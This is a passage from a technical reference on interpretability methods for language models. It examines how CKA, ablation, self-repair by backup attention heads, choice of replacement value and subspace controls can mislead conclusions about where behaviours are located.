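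In language models, the massive activations described earlier act as outliers of this kind and can raise or lower CKA. If one direction dominated each of two sets of activations as strongly as PC1 does in Qwen-2.5-7B, and the large values fell on the same tokens in the same proportions, the CKA between the sets would exceed 0.99999 even if everything else in them were unrelated. To compare the rest, a researcher must first remove those tokens or each set's dominant direction.

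### Redundancy scores from masked activations

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) uses CKA to score redundancy directly, by comparing part of the last hidden layer of image classifiers with the whole layer. In a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial images, a random 10 per cent of the neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer. The paper calls this diffused redundancy because many random subsets of neurons can replace the whole layer.

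Nanda and colleagues also trained a new linear probe on each subset. The CKA curves looked much the same across image sets, but the probe results varied a lot by task. With an ordinary ResNet50, they could discard 90 per cent of the neurons and keep 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects. On a set with 102 classes of flowers, they could discard only 20 per cent. They call probe accuracy the "harder" test and rely on it for the rest of the paper.

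Neither test can distinguish neurons that each carry a full copy of a signal from neurons that each carry a share of it. Suppose 100 neurons each carry s/100 and the next layer adds them up. Any one of these neurons has a CKA of 1 with the whole layer, because CKA ignores overall scale, and a new probe can read s from it. But if the other 99 were removed, the next layer would receive only 1 per cent of the signal, because its weights stay the same. An additive distributed encoding can therefore get a perfect redundancy score. Nanda and colleagues also found that k random neurons perform about as well as the top k principal components, which suggests that the layer's variation has few dimensions and is spread over many neurons.

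Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, adapted the score to individual features. They took 10,000 features from a ResNet50 and hid 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the neurons at random. For a feature with value z and a layer with activations f, the score is

redundancy = average CKA(masked f, z) / CKA(f, z)

where 1 is supposed to mean highly redundant and a low score means that the feature is concentrated in particular neurons. They report that complex features, which become decodable only late in the network, tend to be less redundant.

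Two small examples show why the numbers are hard to interpret. Suppose z is the sum of many independent, equally variable neurons, so no neuron duplicates information in another. Keeping a fraction q of them gives a score of √q. At the three masking levels this is 0.95, 0.71 and 0.32, which average 0.66 even though there is no redundancy. Now suppose a layer has two neurons, f = (s, 10n), and the feature is z = s. The CKA between the whole layer and z is 0.01. Masking the noisy neuron raises it to 1, and masking the other lowers it to 0. The average is 0.5, so the redundancy score is 50 for a feature that exists in only one neuron.

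(These examples use Kornblith and colleagues' formula. The one that Fel and colleagues print multiplies the tables of dot products together before taking norms, which would weight large components even more heavily. It may only be a slip in the notation.)

### Four parallel residual streams

*Ablate and Rescue* compares CKA with ablation in the same transformer, which has 781 million parameters, 36 layers and four parallel residual streams of 1,280 dimensions each. Every layer reads a weighted sum of the four streams and writes its output back to all of them. The model was trained on only about 3.2 billion tokens and passed the knowledge check on just 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so its streams may not be typical.

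CKA between streams at the same layer shows that the four streams form two groups by layer 12. The scores form a checkerboard, which implies that stream 0 resembles stream 2 and stream 1 resembles stream 3. The grouping fades towards the last layer as all four streams converge. Activation patching gave the same division, with activations from a prompt with one word changed having more effect when swapped in through streams 0 and 2 than through streams 1 and 3.

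The ablate-and-rescue test described earlier measures damage as the KL divergence from the intact model. After zeroing streams i and j and restoring only i, the score is

Recovery(+i, −j) = 1 − KL(i restored, j ablated) / KL(both ablated)

The table gives the results in per cent, averaged over layers.

| Still ablated | Restore 0 | Restore 1 | Restore 2 | Restore 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 0 | – | 58.69 | 74.78 | 66.45 |
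| Stream 1 | 84.40 | – | 81.10 | 82.42 |
| Stream 2 | 80.61 | 58.47 | – | 71.51 |
| Stream 3 | 71.14 | 66.56 | 72.80 | – |

The paper concludes that streams 0 and 2 are functionally redundant, because restoring either one undoes most of the damage. It calls streams 1 and 3 asymmetric despite their high CKA, because restoring stream 3 recovers 82.42 per cent and restoring stream 1 recovers only 66.56 per cent. It reports no complementary pairs, in which restoring both streams would recover performance but restoring either alone would not.

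As noted earlier, restoring stream i at the layer of the deletion is the same as ablating stream j alone, so

Recovery(+i, −j) = 1 − D(j) / D(i,j)

The rescue table therefore restates single drops as shares of joint drops. The asymmetry between streams 1 and 3 means only that zeroing stream 3 alone does about twice as much damage as zeroing stream 1 alone (33.4 versus 17.6 per cent of the joint drop). Two single drops of different sizes are not evidence for the claim in the paper's appendix that stream 3 compensates for stream 1 but not the other way round.

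Rewriting the whole table in this way gives the interaction for each pair. The last column is explained below.

| Pair | First alone (% of joint drop) | Second alone (%) | Interaction (%) | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 41.3 | 15.6 | +43.1 | 1.04 |
| 0 and 2 | 25.2 | 19.4 | +55.4 | 0.94 |
| 0 and 3 | 33.6 | 28.9 | +37.6 | 1.12 |
| 1 and 2 | 18.9 | 41.5 | +39.6 | 1.08 |
| 1 and 3 | 17.6 | 33.4 | +49.0 | 1.00 |
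| 2 and 3 | 28.5 | 27.2 | +44.3 | 1.06 |

All six pairs show a hidden load, but this is not enough to establish redundancy. Small KL divergences grow with the square of the change in the logits, so additive contributions also produce a hidden load. The arithmetic that follows is this reference's own, not the paper's.

If two streams make equal contributions that add up and affect the same tokens in the same way, ablating either one alone causes a quarter of the drop caused by ablating both. Restoring either stream therefore recovers 75 per cent of the joint drop. The claim that streams 0 and 2 are redundant is based on recoveries of 74.78 and 80.61 per cent. Recovery would be 100 per cent for perfect copies and 0 for a code that needs both streams in combination.

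For unequal contributions, the square roots of the two shares should add up to 1. The sum is greater than 1 if the contributions affect different tokens, and 0 if they are perfect copies. For streams 0 and 2, it is √0.252 + √0.194 = 0.94. The sums for all six pairs lie between 0.94 and 1.12, so the table gives little reason to prefer copies to additive shares for any pair. Additive shares would also be unsurprising in a model whose layers read a weighted sum of the streams.

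Only streams 0 and 2 have a sum clearly below 1, which additive contributions can't produce if KL is exactly quadratic. Their joint drop is about 13 per cent larger than the additive maximum, so there may be a little redundancy as well as additive contributions. The two lowest sums belong to the two pairs that the checkerboard groups together. Under the additive account, this would mean streams with similar activations have similar effects on the output. With only six pairs, though, the match could easily be a coincidence.

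The quadratic approximation is doubtful here because the paper's plots show KL divergences of up to about 3 nats. In the earlier two-token examples, equal additive contributions gave a joint KL 2.2 to 6.3 times the single KL, which corresponds to recoveries of 55 to 84 per cent. Both figures for streams 0 and 2 are within that range, but so are those of a partly redundant pair.

Averaging over layers is also a problem. If half the layers held perfect copies (100 per cent recovery) and the other half had no interaction in KL (50 per cent), the average would again be 75 per cent. Averaging also inflates the sums of square roots, so it can hide redundancy at particular layers. A better test would predict the joint KL for each layer separately from the summed logit changes, using the earlier correction.

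## How does the rest of the network hide the damage?

Ablating part of a language model often changes what the remaining components do, although the interpretations above mostly assume it doesn't. Every later layer runs on the altered residual stream, and some later components make up for part of the loss by changing their output, which is called self-repair. If a group of heads adds 2.5 logits to the margin for the right answer, and later components respond to its removal by adding 2.2, a researcher measures a drop of only 0.3 and may conclude that the group barely matters.

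### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The prompts asked for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output, passed straight to the output layer, adds to the logit of the model's top token. The ablation effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

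To find out why, they ablated one layer and recomputed the direct effect of all the others. In their worked examples, one later attention layer (layer 20) then contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the top token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. Both changes push the logit back up, but on average they only partly repair the damage.

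DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so encourages backups to develop. Dropout therefore can't explain how the rest of the network hides the damage.

Rushing and Nanda followed this up in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). According to the summary in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, they concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced part of it to normalisation and part to a small number of late MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated.

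Normalisation can hide damage even if no component changes what it writes. Suppose the final residual stream is (4, 3), where the first coordinate favours the right answer, and normalisation divides the vector by its length, 5. The answer's logit is 4/5 = 0.8. If we remove a head that wrote 2 of the 4, the stream becomes (2, 3), its length falls to 3.61, and the logit falls to 0.55. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the logit would have fallen to 0.4. The smaller divisor scales up everything left in the stream, so the logit drops by 0.25 instead of 0.4.

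Rescaling by normalisation seems to be a minor part of self-repair in the cases researchers have checked. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its ablations of GPT-2 small with the normalisation divisors held at their intact values, and the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of the growth in their effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts the share due to normalisation at 4.5 per cent or less for three neurons in larger models. All three neurons also change sign, and rescaling can't turn a component that opposes the right answer into one that supports it.

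### Where 2.2 logits go

The best-studied backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2022) traced the circuit for this task and found three "name-mover" heads that write the correct name, plus eight backup name-movers that become more important when the first three are ablated.

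*Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the three name-movers, and the margin between the two names falls by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. The paper also reports what each group of heads contributes directly to the margin:

| Direct contribution (logits) | Intact | Name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
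| Everything else (by subtraction) | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

By the paper's own figures, the other 133 heads supply slightly more of the compensation than the eight backups the paper credits for it. The combined effect of these 133 heads changes from reducing the model's preference for the right name to mildly increasing it. Part of this change probably comes from the circuit's "negative name-movers", heads that reduce the preference for the right name, because their effect weakens when the name-movers are removed.

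These are the same eleven heads whose joint drop of 1.30 is 1.9 times the sum of their individual drops. Ablating the name-movers (A) gives a drop of 0.28, ablating the backups (B) gives 0.30, and ablating both gives 1.30. The interaction is therefore +0.72, a large effect that ablating either group alone does not reveal. About half of the original margin still survives the loss of all eleven heads.

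### Ranking heads by how much their effect grows

The method that *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes, CoAx, looks for backups by measuring each head twice. Let S be the set of heads already under suspicion (here the three name-movers), let u be any other head, and let z(M) be the model's logits when the set M is ablated. The effect of removing u is

δ(u) = z(nothing) − z(u) with S in place, and

δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S and u) with S already gone.

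The score is the growth in the size of this effect:

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

E is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Half of this variance is the small-change approximation to KL given earlier. But CoAx takes the difference in logits before squaring, so a head whose contribution adds to that of S scores exactly zero. This avoids the false hidden load that KL gives to additive codes.

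The paper proves that measuring heads one at a time in the intact model may not be enough to find a backup. Its proof uses a small model with the output

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)a]·w

w is a fixed pattern of logits that favours the answer. The primary path supplies q, which is 1 when the path is intact and 0 when it is ablated. The backup supplies a, which is also 1 or 0. A third component, n, has an activation of 1 but affects nothing.

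When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever a is, so ablating the backup changes nothing and the derivative of the output with respect to a, (1 − q)w, is zero. Ablating the irrelevant component n also changes nothing, and its derivative is also zero. The two components have the same activation, the same derivative and the same drop when ablated alone, so any score based on these three quantities ranks them equally. When q = 0, the bracket equals a, so ablating the backup removes w, while ablating n still changes nothing.

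### Why testing pairs may not be enough

A second result in the paper concerns interactions among more than two parts. The three-part interaction is whatever the single and pairwise effects leave unexplained:

D(A,B,C) − D(A,B) − D(A,C) − D(B,C) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C)

Suppose A, B and C each hold a full copy of the answer, and any one copy is enough. Ablating one or two of them causes no drop, so the interaction is 0 for every pair. Ablating all three gives D(A,B,C) = 1, so the three-part interaction is +1. A researcher who ran the four arms on each pair would not detect this redundancy.

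*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the change in u's effect, δ(u | S) − δ(u), is exactly the sum of the interactions between u and the members of S. If S contains three name-movers, the sum has three pairwise terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term. CoAx gets this sum from two measurements per head but can't separate the terms, which may partly cancel.

The result also shows that CoAx can find a backup only if the researcher includes every other sufficient copy in S. In the three-copy example, CoAx finds C if S contains both A and B. If S contains only A, B still compensates for the loss and C looks irrelevant.

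### How well CoAx finds the backups

On GPT-2 small, CoAx ranks the 141 heads outside S with an AUC of 0.941. This is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. AtP*, a gradient-based estimate, has the highest AUC of the four intact-model scores in the paper's main comparison, at 0.665. Dropping the interactions of three or more parts from the CoAx calculation lowers its AUC only to 0.927, so most of the signal in this circuit is pairwise.

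The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates how hard it is to find backups using the intact model. The proof shows only that scores from the intact model can miss a backup. Ranking heads by the drop from ablating each one alone gives 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, which also raises CoAx to 0.974. Two scores that need no ablation do much better. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name gives 0.96, although this requires knowing what the backups do. Ranking them by how strongly their output size correlates with that of the name-movers gives 0.93. Both do well partly because of depth, since all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, the two scores fall to 0.788 and 0.776, while CoAx falls only to 0.909.

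The most convincing control replaces S with the wrong heads. It uses the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three, that best matched the name-movers in damage to the margin, size of the logit change, and average layer. With these as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name-movers rather than to damage in general. The method also needs a fairly accurate S. Adding one unrelated head to the correct three lowers the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowers it to 0.74.

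A high rank doesn't prove that a head carries out repair, so the paper also removed the name-movers and froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact run. The frozen heads can't respond to the removal, so the extra loss in margin shows how much their response had restored.

| Heads frozen | Documented backups among them | Extra loss in margin |
|---|---|---|
| The eight documented backups | 8 | 0.57 |
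| CoAx's top eight | 4 | 0.90 |
| AtP*'s top eight | 0 | 1.36 |
| Eight random heads (average) | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Heads outside the documented eight clearly matter, and CoAx misses some of them because it scores heads by how much the *size* of their effect grows after the ablation. Suppose one head's contribution to the margin rises from 0 to 1 after the ablation, and another's rises from −1 to 0. Both repair the same amount, but CoAx scores the first +1 and the second −1, which puts the second near the bottom of the ranking. It therefore overlooks heads that repair the damage by no longer lowering the margin. This may be why AtP*, which ranks heads by their importance in the intact model, selects a set that has a larger repair effect but contains no documented backups.

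Evidence from other circuits is weaker. CoAx scores correlated positively with repair measured by freezing in eleven of twelve tests on four kinds of circuit in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the paper's experiment removed the four main induction heads plus ten more. Averaged over model families, removing the ten chosen by CoAx did 6.7 times as much damage as removing random ones, but removing the ten chosen by AtP* did 6.9 times as much. CoAx's advantage over AtP* is therefore clear only for the circuit whose backups were already known.

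### Removing a whole community of heads

CoAx starts from a set of heads that already seems important. Wang instead uses the model's weights to choose which heads to remove together. He scores how well each head's output directions align with the directions that later heads read, then groups strongly connected heads into communities. One community of 30 heads in GPT-2 small contains all five of the model's known induction heads.

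To measure induction, Wang gives the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and records how much lower the prediction error is on the copy. Replacing the 30 heads' outputs with their averages removes 94.7 per cent of this gain. Doing the same to random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removes a median of 1.9 per cent, and the five induction heads alone account for 60.8 per cent. Wang reports that the community result holds in six models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. In the larger models, a community can include more than half of a layer's heads, which makes a large drop less surprising.

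Wang describes the other 25 heads as nearly inert individually and concludes that they carry redundant machinery. The two drops are also consistent with other explanations, and removing the 25 heads while keeping the five would help distinguish them. A drop near zero would mean that the 25 heads contribute the extra 34 points only when the five are missing, as Wang's reading requires. A drop of about 34 per cent would mean that the two groups' contributions add up. If almost all induction disappeared, the 25 would include heads that the five depend on, such as those that supply information about the previous token.

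### A switch or a constant slope?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposes that some components, which it calls counterweights, always oppose an earlier component in proportion to its signal. Ablating the earlier component removes what they were opposing, so their contribution rises even though they follow the same rule as before. In this account, no component switches on when another fails, although describing backups as "dormant" until they "wake up" suggests that one does.

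The four arms can't distinguish these accounts. The suppressors in the earlier example are counterweights that subtract half of what the writers add, and they produce a hidden load. A switch that subtracts 2 until the writers fail and then jumps to 0 would give the same three drops. The small model in CoAx's proof doesn't distinguish the accounts either. If q could take values between 0 and 1, removing the backup would have an effect of (1 − q)w, exactly proportional to the missing signal.

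Partial ablations can distinguish a switch from a counterweight. A switch should not respond until the damage passes some threshold, while a counterweight should respond from the first step. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports such a test. It scales the three name-movers down gradually and measures the margin lost by also removing a backup. This loss rises from 0.047 to 0.104. The last row below gives each step as a share of that rise.

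| Share of name-mover output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: switch with a threshold at 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction: constant slope | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Backups in GPT-2 small | 0 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1 |

A constant slope fits the data very closely, but the data are averages over eight heads and many prompts. If each head switched on at a different threshold for each prompt, and the thresholds were evenly spread, the average would also be a straight line. Straight curves for single heads on single prompts would rule this out.

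*Every Ablation Is a Dose* runs a more controlled version on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the "core") carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers pair each statement with a version that has the opposite truth value, and set the core to values between the ones it takes on the two statements. A dose of +1 is the core's normal value, −1 is its value on the partner statement, and 0 is the midpoint, where the core doesn't distinguish true from false.

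The researchers fitted a line to each later component's contribution at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ±½. The median error was 9 per cent of the component's full range. According to the paper, this test shows that the response is smooth but does not rule out other smooth curves. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays that pass the core's signal on. This ratio may not be typical, because the researchers chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

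The dose scale also shows that zero ablation can send later components a distorted signal instead of removing the signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 on a true statement gives a dose of −4, which is in the same direction from the midpoint as the partner's value but four times as far. On a false statement, it gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the correct signal.

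A counterweight is a backup only if it supports the behaviour at dose 0, where the core provides no signal. One neuron in Gemma opposes the correct verdict by 2.1 logits at dose +1 and supports it by 1.1 at dose −1 (summed over a true and a false statement). Linear interpolation gives about −0.5 at dose 0, so the neuron would still slightly oppose the correct verdict if the core's signal were absent. It helps at dose −1 only because the core then pushes towards the wrong verdict and the neuron still pushes against the core.

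### Stored and recruited redundancy

Whatever the mechanism, it matters whether a copy exists before the damage. In *stored* redundancy, both copies are active in the intact model. In *recruited* redundancy, the second copy becomes active only after the first is gone. In the lunch example, suppose B is in a later layer than A, and later layers compute sign(a + b) in both cases:

| | Stored | Recruited |
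|---|---|---|
| b in the intact model | ±1 | 0 |
| b after A is removed | ±1 | ±1 |
| D(A), D(B), D(A,B) | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Probe for the name in B, intact model | succeeds | fails |
| D(A) with B frozen at its intact value | 0 | 1 |

The performance drops are identical in both cases, but freezing B distinguishes them. Under stored redundancy, B already holds the answer and doesn't need to change. Under recruited redundancy, B would get the answer only after the ablation, and freezing it prevents that.

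GPT-2 small's backups fall between the two. They contribute 0.57 directly to the margin before the ablation and 1.68 after it, so about a third of their final contribution was already present. The freezing test gives a similar result. With the name-movers ablated, removing the backups lowers the margin by 1.02, while freezing them lowers it by 0.57. Roughly half of the backups' effect after the ablation therefore comes from their response to it, and the rest from what they were already writing.

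### From heads to subspaces

The algebra behind CoAx applies to any parts that can be ablated separately and together, including subspaces, as long as the joint ablation merges overlapping ones correctly. The main difference for subspaces is timing. If a hook removes subspace A at one layer, the network has already computed the component in subspace B at that layer, so the removal can't change it there. A hidden load between them may come from stored copies or from how later layers use the two components, but not from recruitment of B at that layer. If the hook removes A at every layer, later layers can write more into B, and recruitment becomes possible. The freezing test would then hold B's component at its intact values in those later layers.

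Projection may also prevent some of the repair that hides the damage from removing heads. The name-movers and their backups write the same name, probably along similar directions, so projecting out those directions at every layer would remove the backups' output too. Wang's results on GPT-2 small fit this idea. Deleting the two-dimensional subspace described earlier at every layer destroys 92.3 per cent of induction, far more than removing the five induction heads and almost as much as removing the community of 30. But it also raises the prediction error on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, so some of the lost induction may come from wider damage.

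Normalisation could be a bigger problem when ablating subspaces than when ablating heads. When one direction dominates the residual stream, as PC1 does at the massive activations in Qwen-2.5-7B, deleting it greatly shortens the vector, and the next normalisation then magnifies everything else. Running all four arms again with the normalisation divisors fixed at their values from the intact run would show how much of the interaction comes from this rescaling.

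Self-repair experiments haven't yet tested these predictions for subspaces. *Conditional Co-Ablation* works with attention heads, apart from a check that the code also runs on groups of MLP neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* comes closer because it varies how much one component writes along one direction, but this isn't the same as projecting that direction out of the whole stream. In partial projection, h → (I − αP)h, α sets how much of a subspace is removed. A researcher could remove A at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and measure at each step how much further the margin falls when B is removed too.

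## Does a large drop show where a behaviour is located?

Self-repair can make an important part of the network look unimportant, and a large drop can mislead in the opposite direction. The drop shows that the behaviour is located in the removed part only if that part carries information the behaviour depends on and losing that information causes the drop. An unsuitable replacement value, the size of the subspace, or damage to the model as a whole can also cause a large drop.

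### The replacement value

In the lunch example, suppose later layers multiply the payer signal s by x/10, where x is another coordinate that equals 10 on every prompt. Setting x to zero makes the score zero, so the model favours neither name. Deleting s would cause the same drop. But x is the same whoever paid, so it can't encode who paid, and replacing it with its mean doesn't change the score.

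Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a value. Deletion is the loss of the old value's information about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm the new value does, either by making the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or by conflicting with the rest of the activation in a way that never occurred in training. Zeroing x causes only spoofing, because x carried no information about the prompt.

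Resample ablation uses the component's value on another randomly chosen prompt. Like zero and mean ablation, it deletes everything the component conveyed about the current prompt, so when the three drops differ, the difference comes from spoofing. Li and Janson propose *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(X, a), M(X)) ]

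M(X) is the intact model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart the two outputs are. For a subspace, the ablation is h → h − P(h − c), where c is tuned instead of being set to the mean μ, as it would be in mean ablation. There is no formula for the best c, so gradient descent improves it, starting from μ.

Three small cases show how the methods differ. In each, x takes two values equally often. The last four columns give the average squared change in the quantity that later layers compute from x.

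| Values of x | Later layers compute | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 10.1 | x | 100.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| −1 and +1 | x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −3 and +3 | x² | 81 | 81 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, x is nearly constant and only zero ablation does much damage. In the second, resampling doubles the damage because half the time it gives x the opposite value. In the third, later layers use only the size of x, which never varies, so a fair test should find no damage. Mean ablation still does damage here because it sets x to its mean of 0, a value x never takes.

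No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage done by each constant it could draw, so it can't be lower than the damage done by the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. For the median component, the drop from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of the drop from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of the drop from resample ablation and 33.0 per cent of the drop from mean ablation. So spoofing accounted for at least two-thirds of the typical drop from mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the typical drop from zero ablation.

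The choice of ablation method also changes which components look most important. The paper's reference is counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on a copy of the prompt with different names, so that most of the activation stays consistent. The component ranking under optimal ablation correlated with this reference at 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

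Optimal ablation has its own weakness because the constant depends on the test prompts. If 90 per cent of the prompts have the same answer, a tuned constant could push the model towards that answer and hide the loss of the component that normally computes it. Balancing the answers reduces this risk.

The replacement value also affects joint ablation. Suppose later layers sum two coordinates that both equal 10 on every prompt, and the researcher measures the squared change in the sum. Zeroing either coordinate gives 100 and zeroing both gives 400, an interaction of +200. This looks like a large hidden load, although neither coordinate carries information. Mean ablation leaves both coordinates at 10, so the interaction is zero. Zero ablation scored by KL divergence can produce the same artefact, because KL is roughly quadratic for small changes.

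With optimal ablation, researchers must also decide whether to retune the constants for the joint ablation. Retuning can only lower D(A,B), and therefore the interaction, so they should report whether they did it.

### Thousands of small effects

A subspace can also cause a large drop because it makes up most of the activation. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) divides the residual stream into four orthogonal parts. The first is the direction that the output layer uses to score the predicted token. The next two are narrow subspaces, of about 4 and 10 dimensions, that contain the directions in which the rest of the activation varies most between prompts. The fourth is the remainder, which has more than 99 per cent of the dimensions.

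Guda altered one part at a time at a single early layer of ten instruction-tuned models and measured the KL divergence in the next-token prediction. The interventions halved a part or scrambled it while preserving its length, so they are related to ablation but don't delete anything.

| Part altered | Dimensions | KL when halved (nats) | KL when scrambled (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First narrow subspace | about 4 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
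| Second narrow subspace | about 10 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| Remainder | about 2,850 to 8,160 | 0.047 | 2.846 |

Guda reports that interventions on the remainder have 50 to 1,000 times the effect of those on the narrow subspaces, and attributes this to its total size, not to the effect of each dimension. The averages in the table support that explanation. Scrambling the first narrow subspace causes 0.013 nats per dimension, while scrambling the remainder causes about 0.0006, so the narrow subspace has about 20 times the effect per dimension. (This is a rough correction, since it assumes that the effects of separate dimensions add up.)

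The range of 50 to 1,000 applies only to scrambling the remainder. When every part is halved, the remainder has 5 to 9 times the effect of the narrow subspaces. Halving its thousands of dimensions does about as much damage as scrambling the four dimensions of the first narrow subspace. Guda concludes that the remainder's direction matters more than its length. Normalisation probably explains part of this, because the remainder is most of the vector.

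Spoofing may account for some of the 2.846 nats. The narrow subspaces capture differences between prompts, so the remainder probably contains most of the average activation, including large values that hardly change from prompt to prompt. Scrambling moves those values to the wrong coordinates, so the damage could be large even if the remainder carried little information about the particular prompt.

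### Controls for dimension and variance

The usual check on size is to repeat the ablation with a random subspace of the same dimension. Guda used this control in a second experiment. At every generation step, he rotated a 12-dimensional version of the first narrow subspace at a layer about 70 per cent of the way through the network. On story openings, this turned 42.3 per cent of the outputs into a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of more story. Rotating a random 12-dimensional subspace did so for 1.5 per cent.

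This shows that the subspace is unusual for its dimension, but not why. Guda selected it for its high variance, whereas a random 12-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream holds only 0.3 per cent of the variance on average. Rotating the selected subspace therefore moves the activation much further than rotating a random one. Guda's more helpful comparison was to rotate the remainder's own high-variance directions (33 to 51 of them, with 23 to 31 per cent of its squared length), which changed the kind of response in only 6.5 per cent of outputs. So the effect of a large change to the activation depends on which directions are changed.

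A control of equal variance addresses the problem more directly. It can lead to a different conclusion from a control of equal dimension, in either direction. Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of independent coordinates, most of which have variance 1 and weight 1. Removing the variation in one coordinate produces an average squared change in the output of weight² × variance.

| Coordinate removed | Damage | Damage relative to equal-dimension control | Damage relative to equal-variance control |
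|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 100, weight 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Variance 0.01, weight 10 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

For the first coordinate, the equal-variance control is a set of 100 ordinary coordinates, whose removal also causes a change of 100. For the second, the control is a coordinate with variance 0.01 and weight 1, whose removal causes a change of only 0.01. Removing the first coordinate does a lot of damage because it varies a lot, while removing the second does little because it barely varies, even though the model is very sensitive to it.

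Matching for variance can also be too strict. A model may store an important variable in a high-variance direction because this helps later layers read it reliably. Removing that direction might then do no more total damage than removing the same amount of variance from other directions, even if the variable is stored nowhere else. In that case the researcher has to look at which behaviours fail.

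Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, use both kinds of control on nine models. They identify the parts of the activation that change most when someone rephrases a sentence. Projecting out the subspace that changes most altered next-token predictions 17.8 to 398 times as much as projecting out a random subspace of equal dimension. In another test, zeroing the individual coordinates that change most had 5.6 to 26.5 times the effect of zeroing other coordinates chosen for similar variability. The two tests also differ in what they remove and how they measure the effect, so we can't attribute the whole difference in ratios to the controls.

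The controls were also imperfectly matched for variability. Grant and Wang point out that the control coordinates had only 0.13 to 0.53 times the total variability of the target coordinates. This difference is hard to avoid when the target set contains the most variable coordinates, because all the others vary less. If damage were proportional to total variability, the difference alone would produce ratios of 1.9 to 7.7. The lowest measured ratios, around 5.6, may therefore reflect only the difference in variability. The highest, 26.5, is harder to explain this way.

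A control matched for variance works best with mean ablation. Zeroing also removes each coordinate's mean, and two coordinates with the same variance can have very different means.

### Does anything else break?

An ablation can also make the model worse at everything, including the behaviour under study. This may have happened when Wang deleted a two-dimensional subspace from GPT-2 small, because the deletion also raised the model's error on ordinary text. A specificity test checks for this by measuring behaviours that shouldn't depend on the removed subspace.

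Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. To predict when a line will end in text with a fixed line width, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of these averages. Six components captured 95 per cent of the variance in the averages.

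They then zeroed the leading components at one early layer and compared the effect on the loss with that of zeroing a random subspace of equal dimension. Removing the character-count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a newline.

This result also helps rule out the amount of variance removed as the explanation. The random subspace wasn't matched for variance, but removing a lot of general-purpose variance should have harmed predictions of ordinary words too. Newline predictions might still be more fragile than others and fail first under any disturbance. Comparing newlines with other tokens that the intact model predicts about equally well would test this.

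Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a subspace is dedicated to the features that span it, since many other features may share the same directions. They consider the assumption more reasonable for the character count because it is active almost all the time, which makes other features less likely to share its directions.

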